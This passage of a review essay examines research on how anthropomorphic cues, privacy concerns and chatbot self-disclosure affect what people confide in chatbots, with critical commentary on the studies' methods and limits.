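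Jang and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They used anthropomorphism, which they measured by asking students how natural, conscious and human-like Cure seemed. Low disclosure raised anthropomorphism with both pictures, and students who rated it higher also reported more intimacy and trust. Going from low to high disclosure lowered it by about a point with the robot picture and barely changed it with the photograph, so Cure seemed less human when it claimed human feelings under a robot's picture. They estimated that this drop reduced intimacy with the robot-faced counsellor by 0.56 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.98) and trust by 0.70 points (0.27 to 1.21). But students rated anthropomorphism and intimacy in the same questionnaire, so the analysis cannot establish which influenced the other.

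Students did not find the deep disclosures more inappropriate with either picture, so they probably weren't reacting to the awkwardness of a very personal confession from a stranger. Jang and colleagues argue instead that a strong claim to feelings clashes with the belief that machines have none. The scripts also allow a simpler explanation, which is that a chatbot could truthfully report what other students had told it, but not that it had felt held back itself. The researchers acknowledge that the low and high disclosures differed in whose experience they described as well as in depth. Low disclosure may have worked best with the robot picture because it was the most personal thing a machine could credibly say. If so, the better ratings for deep disclosure with the photograph are worrying, since a human face may have made invented feelings more believable.

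There are several reasons to treat the pattern as provisional:

- The researchers excluded 21 people, all from the condition with the robot picture and low disclosure, because many responses had arrived there within a short period and differed from the rest. That is the condition in which intimacy peaked.
- The interactions were larger without the adjustment for students' earlier beliefs. Some groups may therefore have started with a higher opinion of AI counsellors' minds.
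- The researchers had not preregistered the study, and they found the rise and fall by exploring the data.
- A single image stood for each kind of appearance, and no version lacked a picture, although most people use chatbots without one.

The study also didn't measure eeriness, so "uncanny" may be the wrong word for lower ratings of intimacy. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), an older experiment with a film-recommendation bot, found no difference in eeriness between a bot that disclosed emotions and one that disclosed facts. One user responded to an unlikely personal detail with "I didn't know chatbots had a house!", which sounds more surprised than frightened. The students in Jang and colleagues' study only clicked buttons, so their ratings can't show whether anyone would have confided more in Cure.

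### How a cue raises the standard

The counsellor with a woman's photograph and no disclosure scored lowest on every row of the table. Averaged over all three scripts, students rated Cure as less human-like with the photograph (3.09) than with the robot picture (3.54), and as less authentic. If human-like cues simply added up, the photograph should have raised these ratings.

One explanation is expectancy violations theory, which the communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed in the 1970s to account for how people react when someone stands too close or too far away. According to the theory, people expect certain behaviour from a partner, notice departures from it, and judge them as better or worse than what they expected. For a chatbot, this means that a human-like cue both makes an impression and raises the standard by which people judge the next reply. *A review of level-1 visual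 perspective-taking* describes the same process with robots. People expect a robot with a human-like body to behave like a human, so they find it eerie and cold when it moves mechanically.

On this account, the photograph led students to expect a person, and a counsellor who recited general facts fell short of that. The robot picture led them to expect little, so a remark about other students' troubles exceeded their expectations. Words can raise expectations too. In *When AI feels more human*, an interview study of ChatGPT users, one participant said of the chatbot's assurances that it understood and wanted to help, "I can still feel the coldness of those words." The participant was comparing them with the warmth of looking into someone's eyes. A plainer answer might not have prompted that comparison.

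The theory is almost too flexible, however. With the robot picture, a modest surprise improved ratings and a bigger one undid the improvement, and the theory can explain either result after the fact. A proper test would measure people's expectations after they have seen the cue but before they read the reply. Jang and colleagues asked only about expectations of AI counsellors in general, before the students encountered Cure.

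### Names and introductions

A name is among the easiest cues to add, but on its own it seems to have little effect. Liu, Xu and Yao (2023), in *Can you tell me about yourself?*, showed people a sample conversation with a chatbot called "Sam", "Assistant No.1" or "Chatbot", and asked how willing they would be to give it 20 kinds of personal information, such as their address or mental state. Among the 299 people in the analysis, the name made no detectable difference to willingness, and Sam didn't seem any more human than the other bots.

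The bot's purpose mattered slightly more. On a scale from 0 to 10, willingness averaged 6.49 when the researchers presented the bot as a source of professional health advice and 5.91 when they presented it as a companion. People may see a clearer reward in telling a health adviser about themselves, as social penetration theory would suggest, or they may feel more social pressure with a companion. The study was a weak test of names, though, because 82 of the 381 participants failed a question asking them to recall the bot's name, and nobody had a conversation or disclosed anything.

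Introducing a chatbot as a human is a much stronger cue. Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (2025). Twenty-two adults each chatted with "Chatbot D12" and with "Sam", supposedly a human research assistant. Both were the same chatbot, asking questions from the same script about topics such as health, work and social life. Dolan (2025) describes the experiment in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*.

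People wrote longer answers to Sam and felt that they had disclosed more. They also found the conversation with Sam more comforting and ascribed more agency and experience to Sam. Yet most suspected that both partners were chatbots. Laban concludes that the introduction prompts a social response even in people who don't believe it. That is close to what CASA would predict. But each person talked to both partners and could probably tell which one the researchers wanted them to treat as human. With only 22 people, a few who played along could have produced much of the effect.

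People gave longer answers to Sam than to D12, but they may not have opened up more. A longer answer about one's job is not necessarily more private, and the answers to D12 were more emotional, with stronger positive and negative language. People also rated D12 as slightly friendlier. Laban argues that people judge a human-like chatbot as less friendly or trustworthy when it doesn't behave as they expect a person to. The friendliness ratings fit his explanation, but trust did not differ significantly between Sam and D12.

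Both experiments used the name Sam, but only the one that also introduced Sam as human found an effect. This suggests that the claim to be human had more effect than the name, although the comparison is loose because one study measured what people typed and the other measured only what they said they would share. A designer can give an AI a name without being dishonest, but can't honestly introduce it as human.

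How a chatbot writes may be a more useful cue. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* varied a text chatbot's picture and conversational style separately, and found that a human-like style made people more inclined to disclose information.

### What people notice in a conversation

Today's language models give many human-like cues in their ordinary replies, even without a face or a name. AnthroBench, a benchmark from *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), measures 14 human-like behaviours over several turns, because many appear only as a conversation goes on. Software counts first-person pronouns, and other language models judge whether each reply shows any of the remaining 13 behaviours. Kwok and colleagues adapted this method to conversations in which a simulated user shares personal matters. Three models judged each exchange,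 using a definition of the behaviour and an example of what doesn't count.

Several of the behaviours are claims a model makes about itself, such as having emotions, desires, a body, a personal history or relationships. Others, such as empathy and validation, concern the user. According to the intimacy process model, only the second group is needed to make a discloser feel understood. A high AnthroBench score could come from either group, so the score alone can't predict whether a user will feel closer to the AI.

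When people judge how human a chatbot is, they seem to pay more attention to how it converses than to whether it might be conscious. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries talked for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They all knew it was a chatbot. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul.

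Yet on a questionnaire that included the option, 75% of the same people rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious. Either they held a belief that didn't occur to them when they described the chat in their own words, or they took "conscious" to mean something looser, such as alert. This is a problem for research on mind perception, which relies heavily on such ratings.

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's design among 2,400 people in six countries. One set of changes gave it a human emoji, a name such as Alex, an informal tone and less regular response times. The other made it warmer, with more empathy and follow-up questions. Each set raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and both together raised them by about 0.4. Perceived intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change.

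More human-like design did not increase trust in the chatbot in every country, whether trust was measured by questionnaire or in a game with real incentives. It often increased engagement, but only among some groups of users. Its effect on how human-like people found the chatbot was statistically clear in only three of the six countries (Brazil, Germany and the United States). Each country had 400 participants split across four versions of the chatbot, so the study may have missed modest effects in Egypt, India and Japan.

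People also differ within a country. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested differently designed financial advisers on 1,256 people. Among people who knew little about finance, those who found the adviser more human-like trusted its competence more and saw less risk in following its advice. Among people who knew a lot, those who found it more human-like saw more risk. The researchers could not randomly assign how human the adviser seemed to each person, so trust may also have made it seem more human. Still, if a human-like manner makes some people feel safer, they may confide more in a chatbot even though doing so is no safer.

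The kind of person a chatbot resembles may matter too. For *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues ran three experiments with 100 people each. They instructed language models to write like someone anxious or calm, like someone extraverted or introverted, or like the participant or the participant's opposite. People felt more affinity with a model whose traits matched their own, even though they knew it was an AI. An extraverted manner might therefore make a chatbot more appealing to one user and less appealing to another without changing how human-like it is overall.

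Making a chatbot more human-like does not always make it better. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the best version with a human face scored no higher on intimacy (4.11) than the best version with a robot face (4.21). So far, pictures and claims of feeling have mainly changed what people think of a chatbot, and a name alone has not reliably changed even that. There is weaker evidence that cues change what people do. It comes mainly from a very small study in which people gave longer answers to a supposed human, and from greater engagement among some users of a warmer, more informal chatbot. A human-like way of conversing looks more promising than a human-like appearance, because it is what people notice and because it can show attention to the user without the chatbot claiming an inner life.

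## What people tell a chatbot, and whether they tell it more than a person

In social penetration theory, people weigh the risks of disclosing something against the rewards. If a chatbot can't think badly of its users, they have no image to protect and should risk less by confiding in it. They should therefore tell it more than they tell other people, especially about things that embarrass them.

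But a chatbot may lower the rewards too. The designer who felt like a fraud wanted the colleague to understand what the tight chest was like, and a listener that can't understand may not be worth telling. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) found that people built less of a relationship with a partner labelled as AI, probably because they were less motivated to engage. Social penetration theory is consistent with people telling a chatbot either more or less than they tell a person, so experiments are needed to show whether the costs or the rewards fall further.

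### Less fear of being judged

People confided in computers long before chatbots worked well. A 1996 meta-analysis by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler found that people disclosed more on computer forms than in traditional assessments, and that the difference was largest for illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. This may be because nobody else is in the room, or because nobody is judging the answers as they come in. Survey researchers have separated these two explanations by having people write an answer and seal it in an envelope while the interviewer sits opposite. People answer more honestly that way, so the belief that someone is judging their answers affects what they disclose even when an interviewer is present.

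Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested that belief in *It's Only a Computer* (2014). They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken health interview with SimSensei, an animated on-screen interviewer that nodded, asked how well they slept and said it was sorry to hear bad news. The experimenters told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled the interviewer, and others that a colleague in the next room could see and hear them and was choosing its lines. In each group, a hidden person actually chose the lines for some participants and software chose them for the rest, so the study varied the source and the label independently.

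People who believed that software controlled the interviewer scored 16.54 on a scale of fear of negative evaluation, compared with 18.61 for those who believed that a colleague did. Those who believed it was software also tried a little less hard to make a good impression (56.29 against 59.76, a borderline result). Who actually controlled the interviewer made no detectable difference to either score. One participant complained about the supposed listeners next door: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

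The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about half that. The analysis also left out more than a third of the participants, mostly because they didn't believe what the experimenters told them about who was in control. The paper relied on how people said they felt and didn't measure what they disclosed. A companion journal article led by Gale Lucas went beyond such self-reports, and USC Today reported that people in these interviews were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

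The human alternative in this experiment was a stranger watching from another room through a kind of puppet, which is an unusually uncomfortable way to be heard. Even if people prefer software to a hidden observer, they may well prefer talking to a friend, or to a doctor they can see.

Later studies give the fear-of-judgement account some support. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short review of research on conversational interfaces, describes an experiment by Matthew Pickard and Catherine Roster in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice with no body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. Seeing a face may make people feel judged again. The result fits the idea that Weizenbaum's secretary typed freely because no person was listening, and it fits poorly with the view that human-like cues encourage disclosure. Cox acknowledges, though,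 that findings conflict on how strongly a machine's social presence affects disclosure.

Zhou and Li (2024), in *The influence of communicating agent on users' willingness to interact*, tested the role of concern for one's image in three marketing experiments. People were more willing to interact with a chatbot than with a human agent because they worried less about the impression they made. The difference was larger when the exchange involved sensitive information and among people who were more conscious of how others see them. This pattern supports the explanation better than the overall difference does, since fear of judgement should have more effect in those cases. But people who are willing to interact with a company's chatbot may not be willing to confide in it.

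### When people would rather tell a doctor

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found the opposite of what the fear-of-judgement account predicts, even though they studied mental health, where strong stigma should make the account a good fit. They asked 373 people to imagine a consultation in which they first said they felt disconnected from friends and family, and at the end were asked "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Everyone was given the same transcript, but some imagined talking to a doctor face to face, some imagined a text chat with a doctor, and some imagined a chat with a bot called MindGuideBot.

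Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 face to face, 4.23 with the doctor by text and 3.85 with the chatbot. People did not feel any less inhibited with the chatbot either. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that in a high-stakes setting, distrust outweighs the relief of not being judged. But they didn't measure trust, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

The experiment is also weaker evidence against chatbots than it looks. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor by text could easily be chance, so the firm result is that people preferred an imagined meeting in person. People who saw the doctor's text chat tended to agree that they had been chatting with a machine, scoring 5.12 out of 7 compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group, so the study hardly compared a human with a machine over text. Nobody in it disclosed anything, and answering a hypothetical question about hallucinations may be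 quite different from answering a real one.

*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), a survey of people who had used generative AI, suggests that the two opposing predictions may each be partly right. Deep disclosure was most common among people who saw the AI as clearly not human but felt that it followed their way of thinking. Their odds of having confided something deep were about 11 times those of the baseline group. It may be that people open up when they feel both understood and safe from evaluation, which human listeners can't easily offer together. But the survey asked about the past, so people may have decided that the AI thought as they did only after confiding in it.

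Peng, Qian and He (2026) reached a compatible result in *When AI chatbots understand emotions*, using 352 survey responses about three chatbots. People seemed to report high disclosure only when they felt what the researchers call psychological acceptance, a sense of trust, safety and being understood. The survey didn't compare chatbots with human partners, so it can't show whether people feel this acceptance more easily with a chatbot.

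### What people actually say

Researchers can measure disclosure by asking people how intimate they were, counting words, or grading what was said, but each measure is imperfect. Kwok and colleagues grade remarks with a language model, which checks each one for personal information, thoughts and feelings, and marks any it finds as shallow or deep. A remark with one deep element reaches the third of their four levels of disclosure, and a remark with two or more reaches the fourth. The designer's confession of a tight chest and a fear of exposure belongs at the fourth level. Word counts can mislead because a 200-word account of the same designer's office furniture would be long but disclose little.

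*Digital Confessions* (Croes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from before the current generation of chatbots. Its 286 participants had either a human or a chatbot partner, and the partner was either high or low in empathy. People with a chatbot partner rated their disclosures as just as intimate as people with a human partner did. They reported less fear of judgement, but also less trust in their partner.

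Perceived anonymity was the only factor that directly predicted how intimate people said they had been, so the results don't quite support the idea that lower fear and lower trust cancelled out. The researchers see the equal ratings as support for CASA. But under CASA, people behave the same way with both partners because they apply the same social rules to them, and these participants plainly regarded the two partners differently. The similar behaviour they reported may therefore have had different causes.

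Other comparisons disagree on whether people disclose more to a machine or to a person. In Warren-Smith and Laban's small experiment, people gave longer answers to the supposed human but more emotional ones to the chatbot. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites an earlier study by the same researchers in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot. It also cites another team's finding that people were less tense with a robot, though less tension may not lead to more disclosure.

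The topics people talk about seem to vary less than how much they say. In *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?*, Chiang, Laban and Gunes (2025) compared 560 disclosures that 21 students made to a robot running GPT-3.5 with a public collection of 3,512 written exchanges between people seeking advice and licensed therapists. They grouped the messages to the therapists by meaning, and 90.88% of the disclosures to the robot fitted one of the groups. This is evidence about the range of topics, not how personal the disclosures were, since "I'm worried about my exams" and "I've stopped sleeping and can't tell my parents" could fall under the same topic. The robot's own questions had also steered the students towards certain subjects.

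### A listener that forgets

People sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they wouldn't tell a friend, because they will never see the stranger again. If people confide in machines for a similar reason, they should be more guarded with a chatbot that remembers them.

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 Americans talked to a chatbot on two days. It introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation, and to the rest as a companion that would remember it. On the second day, the companion group saw their earlier chat above the new one. The chatbot asked about loneliness and broken relationships in one session and about books, sport and cooking in the other, in random order. The researchers scripted the questions, and GPT-4o wrote a short acknowledgement of each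 answer.

When the questions about loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable with the stranger (about 5.9 out of 7) than with the companion (5.2). When the questions about hobbies came first, there was no detectable difference in comfort, and in the second session people enjoyed talking to the companion more (5.70 against 4.77). One participant, who was happy to start with easy topics, asked, "what risk could come from the world reading what book I like?"

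This fits social penetration theory fairly well, which implies that a partner who plans to stay should begin with shallow questions, while a passing stranger can ask about loneliness straight away. However, the differences appeared only in particular orders and sessions, among many comparisons, so they might not appear in another sample.

The promise to forget didn't reliably change what people typed. They wrote an average of 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, a gap that could be chance. They rated their own honesty at about 6.5 out of 7 with both, which left little room for a difference. People who believed more strongly that chatbots can be intelligent felt closer to the chatbot and enjoyed it more, but wrote less. If people held back because they thought a machine too stupid to confide in, we would expect these people to write more. Perhaps they thought an intelligent listener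 needed less explanation, although the study didn't test this.

### Feeling better afterwards

Whether disclosure to a machine helps is a separate question from how much people disclose. In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner set three hypotheses against each other:

- The benefits are smaller with a chatbot, because relief depends on feeling understood and people don't think a program can understand them.
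- The benefits are greater, because people who don't fear judgement disclose more deeply and so get more out of it.
- The benefits are the same, because people respond to a computer socially, as CASA claims.

Their experiment took place on an online chat platform, and *Replika in the Metaverse* gives the sample as 98 people. Participants talked either about a concern and how they felt about it, or about their schedule for the day. The experimenters told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that a person wrote the replies in every conversation, because the chatbots of the time couldn't respond well to emotional disclosure.

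People who had talked about their feelings were in a better mood and more optimistic afterwards than those who had talked about their schedules. They also felt more understood and warmer towards their partner. The benefits were about the same whether people thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person, and so was the amount they disclosed. Ho and colleagues took this as support for the third hypothesis.

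A finding of no difference among 98 people is fairly imprecise. With roughly 49 people under each label, the true effect of the label could be as large as about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, even if the averages were identical. The hypotheses concern whether the label changes the *extra* benefit of talking about feelings, which is harder to detect. By the same rough calculation, the experiment could have missed a change of up to about 0.8 standard deviations. The result makes it unlikely that the chatbot label eliminates a large benefit, but it can't establish that the benefit is the same under both labels.

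Ho's later accounts are also more cautious. In a Stanford dissertation, Ho (2018) reported that disclosure behaviour and future well-being did differ with the partner's identity. The Public Health Post article mentions further research in which chatbot partners were more distracting than human ones in some conversations, and ultimately worse.

Language models have since made it possible to run the experiment the other way round, with a machine writing every reply. *Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026) did this with 279 people, who vented to what they believed was either an AI or a human helper. Stress and loneliness fell and the sense of support rose by comparable amounts in both groups. The sample is nearly three times the size of Ho's, so it considerably narrows the range of plausible label effects, to very roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction.

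Ho's experiment suggests that a person's replies can still help when they are labelled as a chatbot's. In Hu's, labelling a machine's replies as human didn't seem to improve them much. Neither experiment compared human replies with AI replies. Both of Hu's groups received replies, so some of the relief may have come just from putting a bad day into words. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites two studies in which people in a bad mood benefited more from confiding in a robot than from writing in a journal or on social media. A responsive listener therefore seems to provide some extra benefit, even when it is a machine.

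People can feel relief after one conversation with a chatbot and still have lower well-being over longer periods. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, and that the link was stronger among those who disclosed more. Unhappy people may have more to confide, so this doesn't show that confiding harmed them. But the finding makes it risky to treat heavy disclosure as a sign that a chatbot is helping.

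### The company behind the listener

Confessing to a chatbot can still make someone vulnerable. The chatbot can't gossip about the designer, but the confession goes to a company's servers, and the company can store it, analyse it or lose it in a data breach.

Sandra Petronio developed communication privacy management theory to explain how people handle private information in human relationships. It holds that people regard this information as something they own, and set rules about who may have it. When they tell someone, that person becomes a co-owner, and the two have to agree on who else may know. If one of them breaks the rules, this causes what Petronio calls turbulence, and they renegotiate. For example, a designer who hears that a colleague has repeated a private story can at least confront the colleague.

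Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, applied the theory to interviews with 15 users of companion apps, most of whom mainly used Replika. They distinguish horizontal privacy, which concerns the conversational partner, from vertical privacy, which concerns the institution holding the data. When friends message each other through an app, the partner and the institution are separate, but a user talking to an AI companion discloses to both at once.

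Most interviewees saw little horizontal risk. One said of her Replika that "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Some still followed human manners, such as not saying things about friends that they would be afraid of the friends hearing. They worried more about the company, so they held back full names, photographs and social security numbers, and several gave false names. Yet they talked about their mental health, finances and family troubles.

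*Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a survey of more than 1,100 people about sexual-health chatbots (the acronym does not refer to Computers Are Social Actors), also found that people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that identified them. Theories of closeness don't lead us to expect this, because a human confidant usually knows someone's name long before hearing their secrets. The preference makes sense if anonymity makes people willing to disclose, as *Digital Confessions* suggests. But withholding a name may protect them less than they think, since a detailed enough account of someone's job, illness and family can still identify them.

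Human-like design can also weaken these precautions. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees found it easy to "overshare, especially by mistake", and another was more careful with ChatGPT, which felt like a "very intelligent box", than with a companion that seemed to have an identity. Others said they confided more as they got used to their companion. Several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it having too much of their data, because they saw the conversations as the basis of the relationship.

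Chiu and Foote call the result simulated co-ownership. Users feel that they share the information with their companion, but the companion can't agree to a rule about it or keep a secret from the company that runs it. One interviewee was content for their companion to share what it knew with "whatever tech family she feels comfortable with". In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the forgetful stranger promised people that it wouldn't remember the conversation, but the researchers logged every message, although they didn't read them. Users can see whether a chatbot appears to forget, but they can't directly see whether anyone keeps the transcript.

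People can withhold information because of how an institution might use it, even when the social risk of disclosing it is low. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, discuss soldiers who withhold psychological symptoms because their answers go into their military records. Soldiers would still have that reason with an interviewer that can't judge them if its transcript went into the same records.

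People who confide in a chatbot can therefore be vulnerable, but not in the way that theories of closeness describe. When the designer risks confiding in a colleague, the colleague can see the trust involved and repay it by being kind and keeping quiet. The risk of a data breach doesn't bring the designer and the chatbot closer in this way, because the designer may not be thinking about the company at all and the chatbot can't protect the designer from a breach.

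## What happens when the chatbot talks about itself

When the designer admitted to feeling like a fraud, the colleague confessed in return to being sick before a client pitch. This is a normal response between people. *From Perception to Behavior* (Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, 2013) describes reciprocity as one of the norms that self-disclosure researchers observe most often, and notes that people think it inappropriate to answer a confession with small talk. Some chatbot designers have therefore made their chatbots disclose something about themselves, hoping users will do the same.

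### Why people return a confidence

People respond to a disclosure with one that matches how intimate it seemed to them, which may not be how intimate the speaker meant it to be. Jiang and colleagues had 85 students draw up tips for new undergraduates, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The partner included either intimate or unremarkable details in the tips. Students who worked by text chat found the intimate details more intimate than those who worked face to face did, and disclosed more intimate things in return. Jiang and colleagues think people read more into each remark when they have little else to go on. If so, a text chatbot's disclosures might also seem more intimate than they would in speech.

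There are at least three explanations for reciprocity:

- In the exchange explanation, a disclosure creates an imbalance, because the speaker is now exposed and the listener knows more than the speaker does. The listener restores the balance by revealing something of similar value.
- In the trust explanation, a disclosure shows that the speaker trusts the listener enough to risk rejection or ridicule, so the listener feels safer confiding in return.
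- In the modelling explanation, which Rubin proposed in 1975, people who have just met aren't sure how personal to be, so they copy their partner.

Only the trust explanation clearly requires a partner with an inner life, or at least a user who believes the partner has one, because a partner with nothing to lose takes no risk by confiding. Taken literally, the exchange explanation also requires an inner life, since a machine gives nothing up. But if people apply social rules to machines out of habit, as CASA claims, they could feel they owe a machine an answer. The modelling explanation doesn't require an inner life, and a sample answer printed at the top of a form might work as well as a chatbot's disclosure.

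The pilot study *Knowing me, knowing you* came close to testing the sample-answer idea. Participants answered six open questions on the web, some of them after reading personal information about the experimenter. Those who had read it revealed more about themselves than those who hadn't, but raters did not find their answers significantly more intimate. Reading someone else's disclosure may therefore show people how much to write without making their answers more intimate.

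If trust were the cause, people should also trust a partner more when its disclosures lead them to open up. In *Trusting strangers*, an experiment with people who met online, strangers who took turns disclosing liked each other more than those whose disclosures were not reciprocal. But in a 2006 Korean experiment, Park, Lee and Yoon found that people disclosed more deeply to a computer character that had disclosed more deeply to them, yet liked and trusted it less. Participants also expected to become closer in the long run to a character that began with more general remarks. These results are hard to reconcile with the trust explanation. They are consistent with both exchange and modelling, because people can return a disclosure, or copy one, even when they don't like their partner.

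### Disclosures and questions

*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) had already shown that people could reciprocate a computer's self-disclosure as they do another person's. They were more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer that disclosed something to them, and the sequence of the exchange also mattered. A second experiment found that intimate exchanges could affect how people behaved as consumers in later interactions. Computers in 2000 couldn't compose a personal remark to suit the user, so these findings are about disclosures written in advance. They show that a machine's disclosure can change behaviour, but not that people felt closer to the machine.

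A study of a more talkative chatbot had a less encouraging result. In *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022), Croes, Antheunis and colleagues analysed 420 conversations between 60 people and Kuki (formerly Mitsuku), a chatbot Steve Worswick developed in 2005. Kuki plays an 18-year-old from Leeds. It was among the best social chatbots of its day, though it often replied inappropriately and couldn't follow a conversation the way current language models can. Each person talked to it seven times over three weeks, for at least five minutes each time. Coders split the transcripts into single statements and labelled each one.

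Users and Kuki disclosed about equally often, in 25% and 23% of their statements, but users' disclosures were more intimate, averaging 1.63 on a three-point scale compared with 1.20 for Kuki's. Kuki asked questions in 28% of its statements, compared with 21% for users. In conversations where Kuki asked more questions, users disclosed more, and when its questions were more intimate, users' disclosures were too. How much Kuki disclosed had no detectable link to how much users reciprocated. Its disclosures may have been associated with more intimate ones from users, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

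Croes and colleagues conclude that Kuki drew disclosures from people without returning them. That is a little too strong, since 9% of Kuki's statements counted as reciprocal disclosures, compared with 16% of users'. The coding scheme also counted answering a question as a form of reciprocity, which raises the score of whichever partner is asked more questions. The analysis compared whole conversations instead of following them turn by turn, so it can't show who was responding to whom.

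The result still suggests that simply asking people questions can get them to open up, so an experiment on disclosure has to keep the questions the same. *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, by Park, Park and Seo, describes a 2025 comparison of two chatbots that asked students the same questions about stress, but one talked about its own worries first. Students named their stressors more concretely to that one. The stress levels estimated from its conversations also agreed better with a standard questionnaire (0.94 within one point, compared with 0.86). This suggests that a chatbot's disclosure can at least make people's answers more informative than the same questions would alone.

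### Three weeks with a disclosing chatbot

Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts in an experiment published in 2020, which Lee (2021) reports in detail in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*. For three weeks, 47 students in Japan spent seven to ten minutes a day with a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot asked every student about their mood and their day. Every other day it also asked two sensitive questions, such as whether anyone had ever abused them or how they would prefer to die.

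Two of the three groups also made small talk with the chatbot. In one, it made general remarks with little personal content, and in the other its remarks expressed deeper thoughts and feelings. The researchers wrote these lines in advance and used Google's Dialogflow software to handle unexpected replies. The chatbot disclosed nothing outside the small talk.

The group that heard deep disclosures wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions, followed by the group that heard shallow disclosures. Both groups also revealed more about their feelings than the group without small talk, and the gap widened after about the eleventh day. The groups did not detectably differ in how private the facts they revealed were. When they wrote about their day, the two small-talk groups wrote more but not more deeply.

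Intimacy with the deeply disclosing chatbot rose from 4.93 after the first week to 5.87 after the third, on a seven-point scale. It rose less with shallow disclosure (4.38 to 5.13) and with none (4.43 to 4.75), and those changes could be due to chance. Trust did not rise reliably in any group.

The group without disclosure is a poor baseline because its chatbot made no small talk. One member said the experience was "like answering a survey every day". A friendlier chatbot that told no stories about itself might have done much better. The comparison between deep and shallow disclosure is fairer, and there the effect on what students revealed is modest. Those who heard deep disclosures wrote longer answers to the sensitive questions, but they did not reveal reliably deeper feelings. The experiment offers good evidence that people reveal more to a sociable chatbot than to a questionnaire, and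 weaker evidence that they match the depth of its disclosures.

The students' comments fit the exchange explanation best. One said that because the chatbot shared its experiences, "it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously". Copying could explain some of the effect, but they couldn't simply copy an answer, because the chatbot disclosed during small talk and the students opened up when answering other questions. Some also expected more in return than they got. One who had hoped for advice felt that the chatbot "did not care what I shared".

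The researchers had told the students that the chatbot was built on a human counsellor's background and experience, so the students could take its stories as true of a real person, even if not of the chatbot. The experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to a life story they knew was made up.

### When disclosure gets in the way

The complaint about the uncaring chatbot suggests that reciprocity does not always help. Listeners who tell their own story can make someone feel understood, but they can also turn the conversation away from the person who needed help.

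Meng and Dai (2021), in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure and emotional support separately. Participants in an online experiment discussed a source of stress in their lives with a chatbot or a human partner. The partner gave emotional support, disclosed something in return, did both, or did neither. The study predates language models that can improvise such a conversation, so a script or a hidden person most likely supplied the chatbot's replies.

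Emotional support reduced stress and worry by making the partner seem supportive, and this effect was stronger when the partner was human. Disclosure strengthened the effect of support on worry. But a chatbot that disclosed without offering support relieved less stress than one that didn't respond to the person's stress at all.

One plausible reason is that talking about oneself in reply to someone's trouble looks self-absorbed without some sign of concern. Advice about conversations between people can mislead a chatbot designer here. EBSCO's *Self-disclosure*, a reference article, recommends answering a friend's fear of failure by admitting similar feelings or showing understanding, and advises against superficial reassurance. Between friends, admitting the same fear can express sympathy, because the friend has felt it too and chosen to say so. A chatbot's admission may not carry that meaning,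 so the chatbot has to express sympathy separately.

### A persona with the user's own problem

Lee's chatbot told everyone in a group the same stories, but a language model can invent a story to suit each user. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes disclosure more effective. They recruited 210 people to talk about their careers and analysed data from the 170 who passed an attention check and kept to the topic. GPT-4o wrote all the chatbot's replies.

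Participants first described a concern. One group then talked to a chatbot without a persona, and another to a chatbot that added brief, generic disclosures such as "I've felt that too". For the third group, the system generated five fictional people who had faced the participant's problem, and the participant chose one to talk to. A student worried about getting into AI research might talk to a 26-year-old computer science graduate who had struggled to do the same and could describe what had helped.

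The matched persona scored highest on every measure of rapport, especially the relevance of the conversation and users' sense of a bond with the chatbot. Generic disclosure scored only slightly better than none. The matched persona had a smaller advantage on general measures of the experience, such as engagement and satisfaction, and generic disclosure had no consistent advantage on them.

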